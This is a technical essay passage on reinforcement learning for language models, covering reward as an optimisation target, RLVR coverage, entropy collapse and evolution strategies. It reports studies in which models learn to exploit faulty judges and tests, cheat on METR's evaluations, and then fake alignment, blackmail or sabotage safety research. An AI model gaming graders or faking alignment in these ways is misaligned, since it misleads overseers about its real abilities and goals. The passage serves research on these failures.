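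The softmax calculation for a single choice gives an idea of how fast this pressure acts. Suppose the two options are seeking reward, which earns 1, and completing the task, which earns 0.99. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, seeking reward becomes the more likely strategy after about 13,500 steps if its starting probability is 1%, and after about 125 million steps if it is one in a million. Christiano is right about the direction of the pressure, but the outcome of a finite training run depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start.

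Steve Byrnes, whose position is between the two, thinks an agent won't necessarily seek reward. Its early experience might lead it to value the task, and it might then avoid situations that would change its values. Other features of training, such as penalties on the weights, could also override a slight advantage in reward. Christiano doubts that incomplete exploration would keep an agent from seeking reward unless reward and task agreed perfectly in practice.

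The last step of Turner's argument has the least support. It requires an agent that can predict how future updates would change it and acts to prevent those changes. Jacob Cannell replied that such an agent could also predict the extra reward and would pursue it unless it had some other reason not to. Turner mainly compares the agent to people who avoid addictive drugs, but this is weak evidence about artificial agents, since human motivation may depend on much more than learning from reward.

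Part of the dispute is about what "optimise" means. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An algorithm can move a network's weights toward higher expected reward without making the network represent or value reward.

Language models complicate the matter, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse them. These models are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so working out what a grader will accept may not be a rare strategy at the start. But a model that exploits a faulty test may have learned only that passing the test counts as finishing the task, without valuing reward for its own sake.

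### Which flaw training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept short, empty or formulaic answers that contain no solution. For 14 patterns of such answers, the researchers measured how often the model produced each one before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They called the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure.

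With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one. If how often a pattern is sampled matters as much as how often the judge wrongly accepts it, training should exploit the first pattern sooner.

The untrained model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs from a starting model without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore mixed each pattern into a short fine-tuning stage, where it made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

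The model then learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. That pattern had the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the model's most frequent pattern in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in these runs. The time until exploitation was roughly proportional to one over the exposure, so halving how often the model tried a pattern about doubled the wait.

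All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The training method was GRPO, a form of policy gradient that samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a reward of 1 produces an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. If it accepts only one answer, the advantage is 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets an advantage of only 0.5. An exploit therefore has a larger effect on training when honest answers rarely succeed.

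In additional runs with only two patterns mixed in, a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes overtook the first exploit later in training. In one run, however, the more accepted pattern had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the lower-scoring exploit stayed. This shows that local search can get stuck among unwanted policies as well as wanted ones.

A more accurate judge did not necessarily prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, one fine-tuned from the other. The fine-tuned judge graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it also accepted more of the empty patterns that the model being trained was likely to try. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the other judge in only one.

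These experiments are good evidence that how often a model tries an exploit affects which exploit it learns, because the researchers changed that frequency directly. But the experiments used one small starting model and simple patterns. An exploit that requires several actions in the right order may be harder to sample and to count in advance.

### Models that know the exploits in advance

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more complicated kind of exploit in November 2025. They gave models information about possible exploits, then trained them on programming tasks from production training environments with known weaknesses. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tasks went on to fake agreement with their trainers' goals, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. The most reliable mitigation was "inoculation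 prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable.

Jose and Stastny repeated the main idea with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions would fail, and described the possible exploits in the prompt. In the runs where the model learned to use the exploits, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training.

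They then measured misalignment through simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The scores rose only in runs that learned to exploit the tests. With inoculation prompts, the model still used the exploits, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned them. The evidence for this mitigation is mixed, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their replication.

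In a second set of runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The documents described the exploits and presented using them as compatible with good behaviour, because doing so helps developers find weaknesses. Nearly every run then learned to exploit the tests within 10 to 15 training steps, faster and more reliably than without the documents.

Unlike the prompts, the documents increased misalignment. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked, but after training it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents or inoculation prompts. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour instead of breaking it.

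The tests were equally easy to exploit with and without the documents, but the documents changed how likely the model was to try an exploit and so receive reward for it. They also made exploiting the tests seem more acceptable, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also doesn't show how often models find exploits without help, because even the runs without documents had hints in the prompt.

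### How to score a cheating model

Exploits also affect how researchers measure a model's ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

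The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures is METR's standard method, and it matches the intended reward, since a cheating model hasn't solved the task as set. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program, and the result is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

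METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warns that the cheating rate can depend on the wording of prompts and tasks as well as on the model.

### When weak search hides a flaw

If a training run produces no reward hacking, the reward may be sound, or the search may not have reached its flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a failed attempt to produce reward hacking by training Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, directly on programming tasks. In *Steering RL Training*, the smaller Qwen3-4B did learn to interfere with the code that checked its answers, without hints or earlier training on the exploit. The tasks were different, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of model size, but it shows that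 failing to find an exploit in one environment is weak evidence about another.

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the intended reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically.

This is because expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the true and proxy returns are both linear in these frequencies. Unless they rise in exactly the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. Gradient ascent on the proxy may not move in that direction, and can increase both returns for a long time. With a finite set of policies, there are always useful proxies that aren't hackable, but a proxy that isn't hackable on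 a small set can become hackable when a stronger agent has more policies to choose from.

Better search can expose a flaw, as when Go-Explore found the treasure-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect on language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence about this one family of models. The search method may also matter, and some researchers claim that evolution strategies lead to less reward hacking.

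Weak search can also miss the behaviour the designers want, so it is not a dependable protection. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their grid games. Training raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden one. They attribute this to the models already being competent enough to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discovered a safer one. Larger models, prompts to explore and entropy bonuses did not solve the problem.

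Better exploration can therefore help when the intended behaviour also earns the most proxy reward, as completing laps did in Boat Race. When an exploit earns more, as in CoastRunners, the designers have to change the reward or rule out the exploit. Ruling out one exploit may not be enough. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one of the patterns, as a developer might after noticing it. Training then exploited another pattern in all four runs, and in three of them it was the one they had predicted from exposure.

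## Reinforcement learning on language models: can it find what the base model rarely does?

The language models that learned to fool a judge exploited answer patterns they already produced occasionally. The same limit applies to correct solutions, because policy gradient can directly strengthen a solution only after the model has sampled it. A base model, meaning a pretrained language model before reinforcement learning, may solve a hard problem once in ten attempts, once in a million or effectively never. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also produces solutions that the base model lacks or only makes its existing ones more frequent.

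### Rewards from a checking program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. The policy is the language model, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the objective as the expected reward r over problems and the answers the model samples. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is exactly right or if code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The height of the reward surface is therefore the model's success rate on the training problems.

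Many RLVR runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as Lyu and colleagues did. It gives each answer in a group of G the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. PPO usually trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. If one answer in a GRPO group of 16 is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage.

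GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on updates. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The token's term in the objective is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. For a positive advantage, the term stops pushing once ρ passes 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 stops at about 0.012 until the model samples new answers.

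### Groups that carry no signal

If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every answer is right. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the share of groups that carry any signal is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of 16:

| Success rate p | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
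| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% |

When the success rate is 0.001, a batch of 128 problems contains about two useful groups, meaning groups with at least one correct answer. Larger groups are more likely to include one but take more compute. At a success rate of p, the model needs an average of 1/p answers to find its first correct one, regardless of group size.

Even with exact gradients, the reward surface is nearly flat at low success rates. Suppose each complete answer has its own softmax score. As in the single choice among three options, the slope for an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is the success rate p. The slopes of all the correct answers then add up to p(1 − p), and those of the wrong answers to −p(1 − p). The variance of the reward is also p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about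 0.001 when p is 0.001.

Noam Razin and colleagues proved a related result for language models whose answers share weights. The gradient for a problem vanishes when the reward varies little among the model's answers, even if a much better policy exists. This applies to graded rewards too, so training can be slower with a scorer that ranks answers perfectly but gives them nearly identical scores than with a less accurate one that gives more varied scores.

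Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates. In a group of 16 with one success, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division makes the update about four times larger. It does not help a group without a success. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples others in their place. According to Yue and colleagues, this requires three to six times as many samples per batch. Replacing these groups makes batches more useful but directs training towards problems the model already solves sometimes.

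When a model's reward stays at zero, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends supervised fine-tuning on worked examples first, then partial credit if necessary. Partial credit gives the flat reward surface a slope, but it also creates a proxy reward that the model may exploit.

### How much the base model must already cover

Theorists use "coverage" for the probability that a base model gives to good answers. Its role is easiest to see in a common version of the objective, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write as the expected value of

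r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/q(y)).

Here q(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, π(y) is the trained model's, and the second term penalises moving away from the base model. For a single problem, the policy that maximises this objective reweights the base model, giving each answer a probability proportional to q(y)e^(βr(y)). Every correct answer gains by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, so a rare correct method remains just as rare compared with a common correct one.

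The gains can still be large. With β = 10, the odds of success increase about 22,000-fold, which raises a success rate of one in a million to about 2%. With a penalty coefficient 1/β of 0.001, which Yue and colleagues tried in one experiment, the factor is e^1000 and the optimal policy would solve the problem practically every time. The obstacle is sampling a correct answer in the first place. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p samples, or three million when the success rate p is one in a million.

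Dylan Foster and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in 2025 for a simplified class of models. An algorithm that can only sample from the base model must run longer as coverage gets worse, however it uses the samples.

Training on many problems at once can teach a model to solve a hard problem even if it has never sampled a solution to it. Suppose the problem needs two skills, and the base model applies each correctly once in a thousand attempts, independently. It then solves the problem once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each skill to one half, the success rate on the hard problem rises to one quarter. This requires that such easier problems exist and that the skills carry over to the hard one, so how often it works has to be tested experimentally.

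### When many attempts favour the base model

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong.

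Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and a trained model always solves one and never the other. On a single attempt, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 5%. With 14 or more attempts, the base model scores higher, and at 128 attempts it reaches 99.9% while the trained model stays at 50%.

For mathematics, the researchers compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions trained directly from them with GRPO. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to the American competition AIME. They also tested programming and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already been fine-tuned to some extent.

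The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts, but the base models generally caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, two stronger trained models started almost 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind.

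A run of GRPO from Qwen2.5-7B shows how the two measures diverge as training continues:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's single-attempt score on the training problems but lowered the share of them it could solve in 256 attempts. The losses are modest and sometimes absent early in training. One of the six algorithms compared finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on both the training problems and the new ones. The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger for long training than for RLVR in general.

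The trained model also solved few problems that the base model did not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical answers. This is limited evidence because the test covered only two problems and perplexity averages over all tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, one decisive step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity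 by only about 1.4%, so the test could easily miss an answer that is ordinary except for a single new idea.

Distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k. A network of this size can therefore express policies that solve those additional problems, so the policy class did not limit RLVR. More likely, RLVR missed the solutions because the model's own samples rarely or never contained them.

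### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach a correct number by luck, especially with 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct.

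The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO on five mathematics benchmarks. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later release of DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, in which a solution passed if any, most or all of the judgements approved it. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

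On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier benchmarks, because the base model also reached correct reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because all the training problems had whole-number answers and many Minerva problems do not have them.

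The judge's errors could have affected the comparison in either direction. If it wrongly approved 0.1% of flawed solutions, a model that produced 1,024 flawed solutions to a problem would get credit for solving it 64% of the time. Wrong approvals mostly help the base model, so they can't explain the gap on AIME. But the judge may also reject valid reasoning that is brief or badly presented, and a base model is more likely to write that way.

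Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved less than 5% of the time. For five of six problems, they found at least one valid solution. Their sample is much smaller than Wen and colleagues' and their base model is different, so the two findings can both be true. Lucky guesses inflate the base model's pass@k, but they don't account for all of its successes.

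Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning and β′ the chance after flawed reasoning, and let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β′)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β′)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β′ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, these are 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours correct reasoning. If a particular mistake happens to give the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, the signs reverse and training strengthens the mistake.

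The theorem requires some variation in the group's rewards, so it doesn't explain how training could start on a problem the model never solves. Training also didn't remove flawed reasoning quickly. When the researchers repeated DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the correct answers still relied on faulty reasoning.

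A higher CoT-Pass@K shows that the model has become more likely to reach a valid solution within K attempts, but not whether that solution is new or one that the base model would have produced once in 100,000 attempts.

### Problems gained and lost

A model's total score can stay the same while it learns to solve some problems and stops solving others, so Wu and colleagues compared models one problem at a time. They define a model's empirical support as the set of problems it solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

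Much of the study concerns ProRL, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. ProRL combines GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring, including looser clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is periodically replaced with the current model. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL's developers suspected earlier studies had stopped training before real exploration began and had trained on too few subjects.

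The comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, except for 256 with OLMo-2:

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
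| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts may be solved in one test and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's losses exceed its gains by 127, which is more than eight times the standard deviation expected from chance. For Phi-4 and OLMo-2, the excess is only one to one and a half standard deviations, so these two models may not have lost any coverage overall.

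ProRL's results differ greatly between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, including a larger version of graph colouring, ProRL solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved only 30%, compared with 40%.

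The puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead are the best evidence here that long training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. No experiment could find a solution that had zero probability before training, because a softmax gives every possible text a positive probability. If a model fails on all 8,192 attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1 in 2,700, but it could be just below that or many orders of magnitude lower. In practice, raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten is as useful as raising it from zero. Pass@k curves that end at a few thousand attempts don't show whether the increase was that large or much smaller.

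ProRL's starting model was also unusual because it had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It could probably solve more problems, at least occasionally, than a plain base model could, so ProRL had fewer unsolved problems to make progress on and a greater risk of losing some the model could already solve.

Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same data set. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%). The starting model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on two. Supervised fine-tuning has the advantage of training on whole solutions, including ones the model would not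 have found.

Gains in coverage can also disappear with more training. In another DAPO run, the model's score on the 2025 AIME with 256 attempts per problem rose from 70% to 73%, then fell to 67% by step 300. The exam has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to one or two problems each. On a larger set of Olympiad problems, the score fell more clearly, from 88% to 80%.

### Entropy collapse

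Coverage can shrink because policy gradient reinforces common methods faster than rare ones. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways, which it uses with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, and every other attempt fails. In the softmax calculation, the slopes of expected reward with respect to the two methods' scores are 0.089 and 0.0089, so the common method's score rises ten times as fast even though the checker rewards both equally. By the time the success rate is near 1, the rare method may have almost vanished, and with it the model's ability to solve any other problem where only that method works.

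Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are, and researchers call a rapid fall towards zero entropy collapse. In 2025, Ganqu Cui and colleagues fitted a simple relation between entropy H and test performance R during RLVR:

R = −a e^H + b,

where the constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As entropy falls, performance rises towards b − a, which it reaches when no entropy is left. The fit describes runs without any protection against collapse. It suggests that they use up their variety to gain accuracy, but it doesn't show that preserving entropy would lead to a higher final score.

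A short calculation explains when entropy falls. If an update adds ηA(a) to the score of each token a, the entropy changes by approximately

−η × covariance of log π(a) and A(a).

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens have high advantages, and rises when unlikely ones do. For example, if a token with a probability of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1 and the only alternative has an advantage of −0.9, the covariance is 0.20 and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the gradient, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities.

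DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit, 1 + ε. If the limit goes from 1.2 to 1.5, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.015 in one round instead of 0.012, so rare tokens that lead to correct answers can gain probability faster.

These remedies can be hard to balance. In Verma's account of training a small search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30 in one version and exploded in the next two. Clip-Higher alone was not enough, and a fifth version used Clip-Cov. This is one practitioner's experience with a few GPUs, but it illustrates why raising entropy is not always an improvement.

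Entropy per token is also an incomplete measure of variety. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem and measured the entropy of the final answers as well:

| Model | Entropy per token | Entropy of final answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL's starting model | 0.44 | 1.30 | 54.5% |
| ProRL | 0.52 | 0.66 | 65.4% |
| DAPO's starting model | 0.18 | 1.61 | 43.0% |
| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.61 | 61.3% |

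Both trained models were less certain about individual tokens but more consistent in their final answers. For DAPO, answer entropy fell from the equivalent of an even choice among five answers to fewer than two. This consistency is desirable when the preferred answer is correct, but it also means that stable token entropy doesn't prove the model is still exploring different solutions.

Raising the sampling temperature after training, which makes token choices more random, does not fully restore the lost coverage either. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

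### Preventing collapse and undoing it

Exploration strong enough to prevent collapse may be too weak to reverse it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows this for self-consistency training, which rewards agreement among the model's own answers because it has no correct answers to check them against. Such training strengthens whichever answer is already most common, so collapse is a greater danger than with a checker.

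Their simplest model has one problem with n possible answers. Answer i has probability pᵢ, and its reward is also pᵢ, the chance that another sample agrees with it. The score of each answer changes at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ),

where S is the average reward, Σpⱼ². The first part is the softmax gradient. The second is exploration, which pulls the policy towards equal probabilities with a strength of c.

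Suppose one answer has a share M and the others split the rest equally. The two parts then balance when

c = nM(1 − M)/(n − 1),

or when all answers are equally likely. With ten answers, only policies dominated by one answer are stable for c below 0.1, and only the uniform policy is stable for c above 0.278. Between these values both are stable, and the outcome depends on where training starts:

| Leading answer's share at the start | c needed to prevent domination |
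|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.142 |
| 0.20 | 0.178 |
| 0.30 | 0.233 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.278 |

With c = 0.2, a policy whose leading answer starts at probability 0.20 ends up giving all answers equal probability. If the leading answer starts at 0.30, its probability rises to about 0.76 and stays there. A designer who adds exploration late therefore needs more of it than one who uses it from the start. This form of exploration also has a drawback: above the higher threshold, the policy gives every answer the same probability.

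A less drastic option is to add a bonus for rare answers, equal to −c log(N/G) for an answer that appears N times in a group of G. When the model has nearly collapsed onto one answer, a typical informative group has G − 1 copies of that answer and one different answer. The leading answer gets a reward of 1 for being the majority, but the rare answer's bonus is larger by c log(G − 1). The rare answer therefore has the higher total if c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of eight.

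This threshold applies to both preventing and undoing collapse if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the program adds it afterwards, the bonus has to be larger, because the division has already enlarged the reward for agreement, and the two thresholds differ. With groups of eight and free-form answers, the calculated thresholds are 1.375 for preventing collapse and 1.554 for undoing it. With groups of 64, they are 0.565 and 1.946, so undoing collapse takes a bonus more than three times as large as preventing it.

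Hwang and Hwang tested the predictions by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 competition-style mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed to a single answer after 200 steps. When they added a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% had. Adding the same bonus after the division prevented almost no collapses. They then varied the coefficient and found that the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after, in line with the theory.

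These runs all started from a model that had not collapsed. The evidence on undoing collapse comes from a simpler test with ten-option questions. In that test, at some strengths, a bonus added after the division kept a varied model from collapsing but did not restore variety to a model that had already collapsed.

Preventing collapse did not make the model better on every measure:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model |
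|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | not given | 60.3% |
| Trained without the bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed nearly all the improvement on a single attempt. For a user with a good way of choosing among 32 answers, the untrained model was the best of the three. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their model of a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank by probability. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but raising that answer's rank requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a checker's verdict.

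### What happens at larger scale

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems that the model answers in a single turn. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training could surpass the base model, and suggest that agents that act over many turns and get feedback from their environment might find more. In a later conference presentation, they described a preliminary comparison with Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, and judged that their conclusion held there too. Magistral Medium was close to the frontier in mid-2025 but is well behind the leading systems of 2026.

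Those systems solve problems that earlier models could not, so the base models of 2025 don't set a fixed ceiling. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning found the new solutions, since developers also changed the pretraining, the data, the tools and the amount of computation per answer. Outside researchers can't compare the leading closed systems before and after reinforcement learning because the developers don't release the base models.

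A better base model also lets the search find more solutions. If pretraining raises the success rate on a hard problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the share of groups of 16 samples that provide a training signal rises from 0.0016% to 15%. Reinforcement learning could then teach the model to solve many more hard problems, even if it is no better at finding solutions that its base model almost never samples.

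## Random changes to the weights of pretrained models

Policy gradient can strengthen an answer only after the language model has sampled it. Evolution strategies (ES) vary the model's weights instead of its individual answers. At each step, ES makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. ES needs only the scores, so it never computes a gradient through the network.

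### Climbing an average of nearby scores

Let ε be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. A copy with weights θ + σε is a random point near θ, and σ sets how far away it tends to be. The average score of such copies is

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)].

ES climbs J_σ instead of J. The derivation of the policy gradient also gives the gradient of J_σ, with a random copy θ′ = θ + σε in place of an episode and the probability density p(θ′) of drawing that copy in place of P(τ):

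∇J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ′) ∇log p(θ′)].

For normal noise, log p(θ′) equals −|θ′ − θ|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ², which is ε/σ. Therefore

∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[J(θ + σε) ε].

With N copies, the program estimates this average and takes a step:

new θ = old θ + α × (1/N) Σ zₙεₙ.

Here zₙ is the score of copy n minus the mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and the step size α includes the factor 1/σ. The update adds the noise of copies that scored above average and subtracts the noise of those that scored below. This works even if J changes only in jumps, as a count of correct answers does, because averaging J over nearby points makes it change gradually.

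Averaging can remove a false peak, as action noise did for some robots. When the flat ends of the curve with peaks at x = 4 and x = 9 are extended in both directions, averaging with σ = 1 still leaves a false peak between 4 and 5. With σ = 2, the averaged curve has only one peak, but it is near x = 7, where the original score is just 4. Copies that fall off the cliff beyond x = 9 lower the average around the true peak. A search that started with σ = 2 and then reduced it could continue from 7 towards 9.

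### Thirty copies for billions of weights

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES) to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The method is easy to run on many machines at once because they only have to exchange random seeds and scores. Each machine can use the seeds to regenerate the noise added to the weights of each copy of the network.

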